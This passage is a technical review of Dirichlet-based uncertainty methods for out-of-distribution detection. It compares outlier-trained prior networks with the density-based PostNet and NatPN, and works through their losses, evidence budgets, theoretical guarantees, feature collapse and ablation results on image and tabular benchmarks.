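In the NatPN paper, Charpentier and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained the prior network with SVHN house numbers as outliers, tested it on unseen outliers from CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, and compared it with an ensemble of five ordinary networks. The results are again AUC-PR in percent, with the in-distribution images as positives. The paper leaves out the chance levels, so those in the last column were calculated here from the standard test set sizes.

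| Test inputs | Prior network trained with SVHN | Ensemble | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (seen) | 99.9 | 82.5 | 28 |
| CelebA (unseen) | 59.6 ± 7.9 | 74.2 ± 0.8 | 33 |
| Out-of-domain images (unseen) | 38.3 ± 9.8 | 89.2 ± 7.6 | 28 |

The prior network led by 17 points on the outliers it had trained on, but trailed by 15 points on faces and by 51 points on out-of-domain images. Face images show living things, as many CIFAR-10 images do, and look nothing like cropped house numbers, so by the formula the network's precision on them should be high. Results varied widely between runs on both unseen families, which fits the explanation that training did not determine the output there and the random initial weights strongly influenced it.

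None of this showed up on familiar data. The prior network classified 88.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 90.0% for the ensemble. Its Brier score, which measures the error in the predicted probabilities, was the best of all the methods compared. Someone who checked only accuracy, calibration and the seen outliers would have judged it the best detector.

On greyscale images, by contrast, prior networks in the same paper beat the ensemble on some outliers kept out of training. A prior network trained on MNIST with FashionMNIST as outliers scored 99.3% on KMNIST, against 98.4% for the ensemble. Another, trained on FashionMNIST with KMNIST as outliers, scored 99.5% on MNIST digits, against 90.8% for the ensemble. In each case the unseen dataset resembled one the network had seen in training, since Japanese characters and digits are both pen strokes. Both networks still failed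 on out-of-domain images, scoring 31.0% and 48.8%, against 66.5% and 82.9% for the ensemble.

Tabular data has no obvious equivalent of a second image dataset, so the two papers withheld classes instead. Sensorless Drive contains electric-current measurements from a motor in 11 conditions. Charpentier and colleagues withheld two conditions from training to use as test outliers and, in the NatPN experiments, used Gaussian noise as the prior network's training outliers. The prior network's AUC-PR was 30.1% and the ensemble's was 32.6%. The lowest score on out-of-domain measurements in the same table, 23.58%, is exactly the minimum possible AUC-PR if the test compares 15% of the data from the nine remaining conditions with all the data from the two withheld ones. With that split, chance is 40%, and both the prior network and the ensemble scored below it, which means they tended to be more certain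 about the unknown motor conditions than about the known ones. The ensemble's result shows that low scores on withheld classes also occur without outlier training, though training the prior network on noise did not prevent them.

### Whether the baselines had a fair trial

Charpentier and colleagues ran the prior networks themselves as baselines for their own competing method, so the quality of these baselines matters. They took some care, searching over learning rates, repeating runs with different initial weights, and setting the target evidence to 100, as Malinin and Gales had. But their appendices give reasons to doubt some of the numbers.

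The PostNet paper reports a score of 78.1% on KMNIST for a reverse-KL prior network trained on MNIST with FashionMNIST as outliers, while the NatPN paper reports 99.3% for the same experiment. A small part of the gap comes from the metric, because chance was at most 17% in the first test and about 50% in the second. Going from a balanced test set to one with five outliers per digit turns a detection precision P into P/(5 − 4P). This function is convex, so an average of 99.3% cannot drop below about 96.5%. The other 18 points or so must come from the networks and their training. The PostNet experiments used three convolutional and three dense layers, while the NatPN experiments used six convolutional layers and wider dense layers, and standardised the inputs to zero mean and unit variance.

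Some of the baselines on CIFAR-10 were poor classifiers. The reverse-KL prior network in the PostNet paper, a large convolutional network (VGG16), classified only 60% of the test images correctly when trained with uniform noise as outliers. The same architecture reached 88% when trained with CIFAR-100 as outliers. The noise-trained network's AUC-PR of 55.4% on SVHN is therefore weak evidence about prior networks, since a designer would have discarded that network for its accuracy alone.

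The version trained with CIFAR-100 can be compared directly with the prior network of Malinin and Gales, who used the same outliers and also tested on SVHN. Their prior network beat an ensemble by almost nine points of AUROC. Charpentier and colleagues found the prior network slightly behind the ensemble, with an AUC-PR of 73.4% against 75.1%. The two studies used different metrics and scores, but these differences alone seem unlikely to explain the reversed order. Each group obtained the result that favoured its own method. A well-tuned prior network would probably perform closer to the result of Malinin and Gales, whose classifier made fewer errors (7.5% against 11.8%).

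The failure on CelebA is better evidence, because that network classified well and detected its training outliers almost perfectly, so poor training is an unlikely explanation. But it doesn't establish that outlier training must fail on kinds of outliers left out of training. The network trained on only one narrow set of outliers, pictures of house numbers, which few designers would choose if they wanted to detect unfamiliar inputs in general.

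### Broader outlier sets

A supporter of outlier training can reply that narrow outliers should be replaced with broad ones. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained ordinary classifiers with an extra loss term that pushes the class probabilities for outliers towards uniform. For CIFAR-10, they took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of pictures from the web, and removed the images that also occur in CIFAR. On families of outliers that did not appear in training, the average AUROC rose from 89% to 98% for CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 88% for CIFAR-100.

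Hendrycks and colleagues also varied the breadth of the outliers. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers had an average AUC-PR of 78.5% on the test families. Using thirty classes raised this to 85.1%, and further classes added almost nothing. The number of images mattered much less than their variety, since 50,000 images from the large collection worked nearly as well as many more. Adding Gaussian noise to training images did not produce outliers that generalised on complex data. This agrees with the weak results for noise above, but not with the result for the forward-KL network on MNIST, where the images are simple.

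Their classifiers output class probabilities but no precision, so the result applies to Dirichlet networks only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because both methods train a network to respond differently to two sets of inputs. A broader set of training outliers also shrinks the region without training data, where the loss doesn't constrain the precision.

Training on a wider mix of outliers can weaken detection near the in-distribution (ID) data. Suppose there are three classes, the target evidence is 100 and both losses have equal weight. At an input where a single outlier family is 99 times denser than the ID data, the formula for the best precision gives 4. If that family is mixed equally with 49 others that have no data there, the outlier density at the input falls to a fiftieth, the ratio of outlier to ID density drops from 99 to about 2, and the best precision rises to 37. Far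 from the ID data, this hardly matters because the ratio is still enormous. For outliers that resemble the ID classes, a designer may have to give the relevant families more weight, not just add more families.

Malinin and Gales's CIFAR-100 network fits this pattern, since it failed on CIFAR-10 even though its training outliers, TinyImageNet, are broad by the standard of the experiments above. The cautions about outlier choice in *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore apply to broad sets too. The evidence supports a weaker claim than either side makes, namely that training on varied outliers helps a network flag many unseen kinds, but how far this holds has to be measured for each task.

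### Running and reporting the test

The tester should collect several outlier families before training and group them by source. Datasets that share a source or style, such as MNIST and KMNIST with their pen strokes, should count as one family, or the table should note the similarity. Some families should be close to the ID data and others distant. In the NatPN paper, Charpentier and colleagues left out CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as test outliers for CIFAR-10 because these sets also contain vehicles and animals. But a classifier that has to reject unfamiliar animals needs testing on such sets more than on house numbers.

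The tester then trains on all but one family and tests on the one left out, repeating this for each family. With four families and five random seeds, this takes 20 training runs. The withheld family must also stay out of every other decision, including the weight of the outlier loss, the choice between precision and mutual information, and when to stop training. Otherwise it no longer counts as unseen. Repeating the test with only one or two training families shows whether training on more families helps on this task. The final network can train on all four.

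Three baselines help interpret the result: the same architecture without outlier training, an ensemble, and a detector that measures an input's distance from the training data in the network's feature space. The ensemble did better than the prior network on several of the unseen families above. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several distance-based detectors among the best at OOD detection, and these detectors need only one forward pass.

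The results belong in a table with one row per outlier family, marked as seen or unseen in training. Charpentier and colleagues print the scores for seen outliers in grey in the NatPN paper, which is a simple way to prevent misreading. An average over families can hide a failure. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the prior network of Malinin and Gales barely detected CIFAR-10 images, yet it averaged 80.9% over the three test sets, close to the ensemble's 80.3%.

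Beside each AUC-PR, the table should state which group is the positive class, how many inputs each group has, and the chance level. It can also include AUROC for comparison between papers. The table should define the spread between runs, because Malinin and Gales report two standard deviations, whereas the PostNet paper reports the standard error of the mean. For five runs, two standard deviations are about 4.5 times the standard error. If the 78.1% ± 4.8 on KMNIST comes from five runs, the spread is ± 21 in Malinin and Gales's notation, so individual networks may have ranged from poor to excellent.

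The table can also show what share of each outlier family the network accepts at one fixed threshold, set on ID validation data. Readjusting the threshold for each family would use information that won't be available in deployment.

Out-of-domain inputs should have their own row in the results table, because a preprocessing mistake can produce them. For images, checking that all pixel values lie in the valid range catches these inputs before the network runs. Measurements often have no fixed range, and Charpentier and colleagues note that even a normal test value can fall outside the interval obtained by scaling to the training minimum and maximum. For such data, the network itself has to detect out-of-domain inputs, so the test should include values well beyond the training range.

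## Replacing outliers with a density: posterior and natural posterior networks

Outlier training leaves a network's precision undetermined wherever neither the training data nor the outliers are dense, which can produce poor results, as the tests on faces and unscaled images showed. PostNet and NatPN use no outliers and instead compute the evidence from a learned density of the training data. Because a density integrates to one, raising it on the training data lowers it elsewhere, so nobody has to specify what unfamiliar inputs look like.

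### The case against outliers

Charpentier and colleagues motivated PostNet with four objections to prior networks. The two already mentioned are that no explicit set can represent everything outside the data distribution and that nothing bounds the precision summed over the input space. They also argue that designers seldom have OOD data, because such inputs are by definition unlikely to turn up, and that a prior network's concentration parameters can fall below 1. Reverse KL removes the incentive for values below 1, but the architecture still allows them.

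The two objections about obtaining outliers are overstated. A prior network does not need to train on the same outliers it will meet in use, and the varied web pictures of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich helped classifiers on many families of outliers they had never seen. Concentration parameters below 1 are not always a fault either, since Nandy and colleagues aim for them. The lack of a bound on precision is more serious, because it let precision explode on unscaled pixels. PostNet is designed mainly to fix this.

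### PostNet step by step

PostNet begins with an encoder, a neural network that turns the input into a latent code z, a short vector of six numbers by default. A separate normalizing flow for each class then gives the density p(z|c) of that class at the code. PostNet multiplies this density by N_c, the number of training inputs in class c, and adds a prior value of 1:

α_c = 1 + N_c · p(z|c).

The product N_c · p(z|c) is the evidence for the class. It integrates to N_c over the latent space, and summing over all classes gives N, the size of the training set. This fixed total is the certainty budget. Evidence is never negative, so every concentration parameter is at least 1, and where all the densities vanish, the output is the flat Dirichlet (1, ..., 1).

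A normalizing flow obtains its density from a simple one, usually a standard Gaussian p₀, through an invertible map g with adjustable parameters:

p(z) = p₀(g(z)) · |det ∂g/∂z|.

The determinant measures how much g stretches the space around z, and it keeps the total at one. PostNet uses radial flows by default, which stretch or compress space around a centre z₀:

g(z) = z + b(z − z₀)/(a + r),

where r is the distance from z to z₀, and a and b are learned numbers. In two dimensions with z₀ = 0, a = 1 and b = 4, the map stretches space fivefold in each direction at the centre, so the density there is 25 times that of the standard Gaussian, or 3.98 instead of 0.159. Three units away it drops from 0.0018 to about 6 × 10⁻⁹. Stacking several such layers produces more complicated shapes. Charpentier and colleagues count about 80 flow parameters per class, against 138 million in a VGG16 encoder.

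A batch normalisation layer between the encoder and the flows rescales each coordinate of the code to mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of training inputs, which helps place the codes where the flows have density.

Suppose a class has 5,000 training images and its flow has learned a standard Gaussian in two latent dimensions. The evidence at distance r from the centre is then 5,000 · exp(−r²/2)/(2π). With two other classes that have no density nearby, the network outputs:

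| Distance from the centre, in standard deviations | Evidence | Precision | Probability of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 796 | 799 | 99.7% |
| 2 | 108 | 111 | 98.2% |
| 3 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 83.1% |
| 4 | 0.27 | 3.3 | 38.8% |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 3.0 | 33.3% |

The predicted probability falls to one third as the evidence decreases, so even a user who ignores precision can see that the prediction has become uncertain. The change is also steep. A threshold that rejects everything with a precision below 11.8 would also reject the 56 of the class's own 5,000 images (about 1.1%) that lie more than three standard deviations out.

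A class with only 50 training images and the same density gets an evidence of 8.0 at its centre, less than the large class gets at three standard deviations. The lower evidence sensibly reflects how little data the class had, but a detector that uses only precision cannot distinguish a typical member of a rare class from an atypical member of a common one.

When an input is ambiguous between two classes, both have density at its code. If each has 5,000 images and a density of 0.05 there, the output is (251, 251, 1), with a precision of 503 and a probability of 49.9% for each of the two classes. Forward-KL prior networks fail to produce this sharp central density.

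### What the loss asks of the density

Charpentier and colleagues train the encoder and the flows together, with the loss

L = ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y) − λ · H(α),

where y is the correct class and H is the differential entropy. The first two terms are the averaged cross-entropy, which rewards evidence for the correct class. The entropy term rewards flat densities, and its weight λ is 10⁻⁵ in PostNet.

A short calculation, which the paper does not give, shows how much evidence this loss wants. If an input has evidence n for its correct class and none for the others, the derivative of the loss with respect to n is

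(1 − λn) · (ψ′(K + n) − ψ′(1 + n)).

The second factor is always negative, so the loss falls until n = 1/λ and then rises. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at n = 1, the evidence Bayes' rule gives after seeing one label. With λ = 10⁻⁵, it is lowest at n = 100,000.

A class with 5,000 images can reach a pseudo-count of 100,000 only where its density is 20, about 126 times the peak of the standard Gaussian in two dimensions. A Gaussian with that peak has a standard deviation of 0.09. The loss therefore favours an encoder that packs the codes of each class tightly together. Batch normalisation fixes the overall spread of the codes, but it does not stop each class from shrinking towards a point. So the evidence is a density whose scale depends on the encoder, not a count of similar training images as the name pseudo-count suggests.

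The loss also distorts the shape of the density. For a clear input with plenty of evidence, the averaged cross-entropy is roughly (K − 1)/n. If the encoder is fixed and the total evidence is limited, its average over the training data is lowest when the learned density is proportional to the square root of the true one. For a standard Gaussian this means doubling the variance, which raises the evidence at three standard deviations from 8.8 to about 40. NatPN's training includes a step that would correct this, in which the flow alone is trained to maximise the likelihood of the latent codes before and after the joint training. In the NatPN paper, Charpentier and colleagues report that this improved the uncertainty estimates for complex flows and data sets.

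### One density for all classes

NatPN separates two jobs that PostNet's flows do together. A linear layer followed by a softmax turns the latent code into class probabilities χ_c, as in an ordinary classifier. A single flow gives the density p(z) of the code over all classes, and this density times a budget B gives the evidence:

α_c = 1 + n · χ_c, with n = B · p(z).

For the ambiguous input above, NatPN would need evidence of 500 and class probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to output the same (251, 251, 1). On an unfamiliar input, the linear layer may still strongly favour one class, but if the evidence is near zero, the prior outweighs the layer's prediction.

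Using one flow is also faster than using one per class. On a batch of 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, Charpentier and colleagues measured 76 milliseconds for NatPN, 89 for PostNet with its ten flows, 62 for a prior network and 362 for an ensemble of five.

The separation also lets NatPN predict things other than classes. Its update works for the exponential family, a group of distributions that includes the categorical, the normal and the Poisson. In each case the network predicts the average of some imaginary observations and their number, called the evidence, and combines them with a prior. In regression, the prior counts as one observation with mean 0 and a large variance. If the network predicts an average of 2 with an evidence of 9, the combined mean is (1 × 0 + 9 × 2)/10 = 1.8. With an evidence of 0.1, it is 0.2/1.1 = 0.18. Since the training targets are scaled to mean zero, an unfamiliar input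 with little evidence gets a prediction near the training average, with a wide spread around it.

### Scaling the budget to the latent space

A budget equal to the number of training inputs works in two latent dimensions but not in high-dimensional latent spaces. The peak density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is (2π)^(−d/2), which shrinks exponentially with d. In 16 dimensions, the class with 5,000 images has evidence of only 0.002 at its centre. The concentration parameter there is 1.002, so even the most typical image of that class gets an almost flat Dirichlet.

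The budget in NatPN therefore grows with d. Charpentier and colleagues tried three versions, e^(d/2), e^d and (4π)^(d/2). The last is the reciprocal of the average density that a standard Gaussian gives to its own samples, so the average evidence on training data with that distribution is 1 for any d. The table gives the evidence at the centre of a standard Gaussian.

| Latent dimensions | Budget 5,000 | Budget e^(d/2) | Budget e^d | Budget (4π)^(d/2) |
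|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 796 | 0.43 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 16 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 3.7 | 256 |
| 32 | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 | 65,536 |

The three versions differ by a factor of about 200,000 in 16 dimensions, yet Charpentier and colleagues found that budgets of this kind were more stable than a constant or the number of training inputs. The encoder probably compensates for much of the difference by adjusting the width of its clusters, since halving a cluster's width multiplies its density by 65,536 in 16 dimensions but only by 16 in four. This fits their MNIST results, where a budget of 1 gave 62% to 81% accuracy in four latent dimensions, depending on the flow, and 99.5% in 16. If the 16-dimensional codes had been spread like a standard Gaussian, the evidence would have stayed below a millionth, leaving almost nothing to train the class probabilities with.

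The budget probably also affects how many latent dimensions a designer can use. PostNet, whose budget is the class count, did worse with 32 dimensions than with 6 or 10 on two tabular data sets. NatPN did better with 16 or 32 than with 4.

Changing a NatPN's budget after training has a smaller effect. It multiplies every input's evidence by the same constant, so the ranking of inputs by precision, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. But the predicted probabilities change, because the budget sets the weight of the evidence relative to the prior.

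### What NatPN guarantees far from the data

Charpentier and colleagues prove that NatPN's evidence vanishes far from the training data, in a specific sense of "far". Their Theorem 1 concerns an encoder built from ReLU units. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and in region l it computes f(x) = V_l x + a_l, with a fixed matrix V_l and a fixed vector a_l. If the rows of every V_l are linearly independent and the density p has bounded derivatives, then for almost every input x

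p(f(δx)) → 0 as δ → ∞.

"Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume.

The proof multiplies the input x by a growing factor δ. Once δ is large enough, δx stays in one region, where its code is δ(V_l x) + a_l. Unless V_l x is zero, the code then moves to infinity along a straight line, so it remains to show that the density vanishes at infinity. The paper integrates the density along the line, but a more direct argument also works. If the density exceeded some ε > 0 at ever more distant codes, the bound on its derivatives would keep it above ε/2 in a ball of fixed size around each of them. Infinitely many of these balls would be disjoint, so together they would hold infinite probability, although the total is one. For radial flows and mixtures of Gaussians, the paper shows from the formulas that the density vanishes at infinity.

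The argument does not require a single flow, so it also holds for each of PostNet's flows. It extends to the leaky ReLU units used in the experiments, because they are also piecewise linear. The condition on the rows is stricter than necessary, since any nonzero matrix V_l sends almost every input to infinity. But the guarantee fails if the encoder ends in a bounded function such as tanh, or scales its codes to unit length. The code then stays in a bounded region however large the input gets, and the density there need not be small.

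The theorem covers the out-of-domain inputs that prior networks failed to detect. In a density-based network, the evidence eventually falls as the code moves in any direction. PostNet and NatPN detected unscaled images and measurements almost perfectly in most of their designers' tests, which agrees with the theorem.

The theorem does not cover unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size. Every correctly scaled image has pixel values between 0 and 1, whatever it shows, and the limit δ → ∞ lies outside that range. The theorem is more useful for measurements without a natural maximum.

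Even for very large inputs, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In a remark after the proof, Charpentier and colleagues write that independent rows leave the matrix V_l with a null space of zero, so that no input feature is dead. This cannot be true for images. With 3,072 pixel values and 16 latent dimensions, V_l has 16 rows and 3,072 columns, so at least 3,056 independent directions in the input space do not change the code. The theorem stands because these directions have zero volume, but inputs close to them can be very far from the training data before the evidence drops.

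In a toy case, the input has two coordinates, all the training data lie near zero on the second, and the encoder outputs only the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. This encoder satisfies the theorem's conditions. With a standard Gaussian density and a budget of 5,000, the input (0.5, 1000) gets an evidence of 1,760, although its second coordinate is unlike anything in training. Multiplying the input by ten gives (5, 10000), whose evidence is only 0.007. The evidence does fall toward zero as the input is scaled up, as the theorem states, but the network is still wrongly confident at a distance of 1,000.

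### Feature collapse

The toy case also shows the main weakness of both methods. The density integrates to one over latent codes, not over inputs, so the encoder can map any number of unfamiliar inputs to a dense region. Both methods therefore lack the same bound that Charpentier and colleagues find missing in prior networks. In the toy network, the evidence summed over all inputs is infinite because the code ignores x₂, even though the budget is 5,000.

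Some pictures must share a code, because a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels takes 24,576 bits and a code of 16 ordinary 32-bit numbers takes 512. On average, 2^24,064 possible pictures share each code. This sharing is a problem when the encoder maps unfamiliar pictures to the same codes as the training data, which researchers call feature collapse. No density model placed on top of the encoder can then tell them apart, because two inputs with the same code get the same evidence.

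The training loss doesn't prevent an encoder from mapping an unfamiliar input close to a training class. It rewards the encoder for separating the training classes and packing each one tightly, and the encoder can do both while ignoring everything that doesn't help tell those classes apart. Suppose an encoder distinguishes cats, dogs and birds by the shape of the ears and the presence of a beak. A fox has pointed ears and no beak, so its code may land among the cats.

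Tight packing has two opposing effects on detection. It helps because an unfamiliar image is less likely to land in a smaller dense region by chance. But an encoder that shrinks the differences between cats may also shrink the difference between a cat and a fox. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested tight packing in a detector that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the CIFAR-10 classes. Adding CenterLoss, a loss term that pulls the features of each class towards their centre, improved classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC on outliers from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray attributes the drop to narrower margins between classes and a distorted covariance. The effect is small, the detector is not a Dirichlet network, and part of it had trained on images from SVHN, one of the three outlier sets.

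A builder can check for collapse by comparing the codes of some unfamiliar inputs with those of held-out training-class inputs. If the two groups overlap, the problem is in the encoder, and a better flow will not help. If they are separate but the unfamiliar inputs still get high evidence, the problem is in the flow. Charpentier and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the latent codes of a NatPN trained on MNIST, and the Japanese characters of KMNIST were clearly apart from the ten clusters of digits. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, but the plot is still evidence against collapse for this pair of datasets. It is weak evidence about classifiers of photographs, where unfamiliar inputs can look much more like the familiar ones.

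One remedy would be to constrain the encoder so that inputs that are far apart get different codes. NatPN has no such constraint, and the NatPN paper contrasts its free choice of encoder with methods that restrict the network's transformations. A constraint would also preserve some of the variation the encoder is meant to remove, because two pictures of the same cat can differ in most of their pixels.

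### What counts as unfamiliar depends on the task

In the NatPN paper, Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of the problem. Their network detects unfamiliar inputs only with respect to its task. If the task is to classify objects by shape and the latent space contains no information about colour, NatPN will probably miss a change of colour. They call this "a reasonable choice in practice". They reason similarly in their remark on the theorem, where they suggest that an input feature that doesn't affect the prediction arguably shouldn't affect the uncertainty.

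Their depth-estimation experiment may be an example of this. They trained a NatPN on photographs of rooms to estimate the distance to each pixel, then tested it on photographs of classrooms, churches and street scenes. The entropy of its predictions separated these from the training rooms less clearly than it had separated clothes from digits. Their explanation is that estimating depth still makes sense for a church, whereas naming the digit in a picture of a shirt does not.

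How good the defence is depends on why the user wants a warning. A shape classifier that ignores colour makes no mistake when it labels a red square as a square. But someone monitoring a camera for faults would want to know that the colours had changed. They could detect the change by checking simple image statistics, without using the classifier.

The defence doesn't extend to unknown classes. Features that separate cats from dogs and birds may not separate cats from foxes, and a fox encoded like a cat is classified as a cat with high evidence. The ignored feature would have shown that this answer is wrong, but the loss doesn't distinguish features that are irrelevant only among the training classes from features that are irrelevant altogether. Charpentier and colleagues name OOD data close to the training data as a remaining risk, but they do so in the NatPN paper's ethics statement, not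 among the model's limitations.

### Why not model the images themselves

A flow fitted directly to images would have a budget over inputs, and its invertibility would rule out feature collapse. PostNet's designers rejected this approach partly because of the computation it requires and partly because such models had already failed to detect OOD data. They cite Nalisnick and colleagues, who reported in 2019 that density models of raw images sometimes cannot tell ID from OOD data. Glow, a normalizing flow for images, could not distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Kirichenko and colleagues examined why normalizing flows fail in this way in a 2020 paper.

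Even an exact density can be misleading in high dimensions. Samples from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions almost all lie about 55 standard deviations from the centre. The density at the centre is about e^1,536 times higher than at that distance, but practically no samples fall near it. If a plain grey image were at the centre, a density-based detector would rate it as more familiar than any real photograph.

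Charpentier and colleagues reply in both papers that a latent space avoids the problem because it has few dimensions and contains the features that matter for the task. The PostNet paper adds that Kirichenko and colleagues also improved detection by using task-trained, low-dimensional features. Having fewer dimensions does reduce the problem. In a 16-dimensional Gaussian cluster, the density at the centre is about 3,000 times the density at a typical code, instead of e^1,536 times. But an unfamiliar input whose code falls in the middle of a cluster would still get about 3,000 times the evidence of a typical training image.

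The NatPN paper cites Le Lan and Dinh to show that densities can mislead in a carelessly transformed latent space as well as on raw images. Suppose a one-dimensional code follows a standard Gaussian, and the encoder passes it through the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. The new code is uniform between 0 and 1. A typical value of 0 becomes 0.5 and a rare value of 4 becomes 0.99997, and both have a density of 1. The classes are as easy to separate as before, but the density no longer distinguishes typical values from rare ones. Neither network's loss trains the encoder to avoid such transformations.

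Whether trained encoders avoid them therefore has to be tested experimentally. When trained on CIFAR-10, NatPN scored well above chance on house numbers and faces, and Charpentier and colleagues conclude that it does not suffer from the flaws of raw-image densities. But those tests did not include CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, whose images are the most likely to share codes with the training classes.

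## Removing the outliers or the density and comparing

A high detection score can have several causes. A prior network might detect unfamiliar inputs only because it trained on outliers, and a PostNet only because its evidence comes from a density with a fixed total. Much of either network's score might also come from the features that any classifier learns. Retraining each network without its outliers or density can separate these explanations, provided that the reduced network still classifies well.

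### PostNet without its parts

In the PostNet paper, Charpentier and colleagues removed parts of their network and measured how well the rest detected withheld classes. They used two tabular data sets, withholding two of the 11 motor conditions in Sensorless Drive and one of the seven classes, sky, in Segment, which describes areas of images by 18 numbers.

One variant has no flows, so its encoder outputs the concentration parameters directly. Another keeps the flows but trains with ordinary cross-entropy. The last two variants use an already trained classifier as the encoder and train only the flows, one with and one without the batch normalisation layer that rescales the codes. The detection columns give AUC-PR in percent, with the known classes as positives and the Dirichlet's precision as the score.

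| Network | Sensorless Drive, accuracy | Sensorless Drive, detection | Segment, accuracy | Segment, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete PostNet | 98.0 | 88.7 | 96.5 | 98.1 |
| No flows | 55.4 | 31.2 | 93.1 | 35.5 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 96.6 | 82.6 | 93.9 | 95.9 |
| Flows fitted afterwards | 98.4 | 71.8 | 93.9 | 99.9 |
| Flows fitted afterwards, no batch normalisation | 15.1 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 58.4 |
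| Chance for detection | | 47 | | 55 |

The chance levels are this report's own calculations and assume that the test compared 20% of the data from the known classes with all the data from the withheld ones. On that assumption, the lowest possible scores are 28.7% on Sensorless Drive and 34.3% on Segment. The network without flows scored only a few points above these minimums on both datasets, so it was usually more certain about the unknown classes than about the known ones.

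On Sensorless Drive, that result is hard to interpret because removing the flows also cut accuracy from 98.0% to 55.4%, so the network had not learned the task. Lacking a density does not always cause this, since the reverse-KL prior network in the same paper has none and classified 99.4% of the inputs correctly. Segment is a cleaner test because removing the flows lowered accuracy by only three points, while detection fell from 98.1% to 35.5%. The other methods in the paper that lack a density, including an ensemble of ten networks, reached at most 58.1% detection on Segment and 50.6% on Sensorless Drive when scored by precision or variance. For tabular data, then, the density accounted for most of the detection performance.

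The loss mattered much less, changing the result by six points on Sensorless Drive and two on Segment. Cross-entropy leaves precision undetermined when a network outputs its concentration parameters directly, but PostNet adds a fixed prior of 1 to every class. With three classes and evidence n for the correct one, the predicted probability is (1 + n)/(3 + n), which is 84.6% for n = 10 and 99.8% for n = 1,000. More evidence for the correct class on the training data therefore lowers PostNet's cross-entropy, and the density's fixed total limits the evidence elsewhere.

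Fitting the flows to a finished classifier lowered detection by 17 points on Sensorless Drive but raised it by almost two on Segment, where it gave the best score of all. Charpentier and colleagues generally prefer joint training, but someone who already has a good classifier can try adding flows to it with little effort. The batch normalisation layer is then essential. Without it, accuracy dropped close to chance, which is 11% on Sensorless Drive and 17% on Segment, probably because the codes landed where the flows had almost no density.

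### How far the result depends on the encoder

The choice of encoder changed PostNet's detection on photographs more than the choice of loss did on tabular data. Charpentier and colleagues trained PostNet on CIFAR-10 with four encoders and tested it on SVHN house numbers. The detection columns again give AUC-PR, and chance is 32%.

| Encoder | Accuracy | Detection by precision | Detection by highest class probability |
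|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 78.6 | 57.7 | 72.2 |
| AlexNet | 80.8 | 67.1 | 73.4 |
| VGG16 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| ResNet | 87.9 | 72.3 | 79.9 |

The scores by precision span 20 points, although the paper presents the results as good uncertainty estimation regardless of the encoder's complexity. ResNet classified best, but VGG16 was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Elsewhere, the paper reports that a PostNet with a convolutional encoder reached 72.8% on the same task, 15 points above the value in the table, with slightly lower accuracy. It does not explain the difference.

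The highest class probability beat precision with every encoder. This score also depends on the density, because the prior pulls the class probabilities towards uniform where evidence is low. But it also rises with how clearly the classes separate at the input, and this extra information evidently helped. Reporting only precision may therefore understate how well a PostNet detects unfamiliar inputs.

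Performance also dropped at 32 latent dimensions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, as described earlier for tabular data. Charpentier and colleagues advise using no more dimensions than there are classes, which is enough for the classes to lie in orthogonal directions.

The type of density made a large difference on Sensorless Drive, where a radial flow scored 98.0% with two layers, 88.7% with six and 87.9% with ten. On Segment, the two-layer flow scored eight points lower than the six-layer one. Mixtures of Gaussians also integrate to one, but they scored only 61% to 72% on Sensorless Drive and 47% to 56% on CIFAR-10 with the convolutional encoder, where radial flows scored 69% to 73%. Integrating to one is therefore not enough for good detection, because training also has to succeed in fitting the density to the codes.

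### Networks with neither component

A Dirichlet network that trains without outliers and has no density shows how much detection comes from the rest of the design. Two methods provide such a control. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed evidential deep learning in 2018, the method whose precision Davies and colleagues found to carry information about the true class. Its loss averages the squared distance between μ and the one-hot label over the Dirichlet density and adds a penalty:

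L = E‖μ − e_y‖² + λ · KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, ..., 1)],

where e_y is the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Averaged over the density, the squared distance includes the variance of μ, which shrinks as precision grows. Sharp densities therefore lower this part of the loss until the penalty outweighs the gain.

Belief matching keeps the penalty but replaces the squared distance with the averaged cross-entropy that PostNet also uses:

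L = ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y) + λ · KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, ..., 1)].

Shen, Ryu and colleagues, in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, showed that belief matching, PostNet, NatPN and the reverse-KL prior network all use the same loss on in-distribution data. Their penalty terms match up to a constant because the flat Dirichlet has a constant density, (K − 1)!, so the KL divergence from it is −H(α) − ln (K − 1)!, which is PostNet's entropy term plus a constant.

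The prior network takes one more step. For a target with evidence v on the correct class, the reverse KL divergence is

KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1 + v·e_y)] = v(ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y)) − H(α) − ln(Γ(K + v)/Γ(1 + v)).

The last term does not contain α. Dividing the rest by v gives PostNet's loss with λ = 1/v. In the three-class example from the first section, with α = (101,1,1) and v = 100, the terms are 1.97, 7.27 and −9.24, which add up to zero, as they should when the output equals the target.

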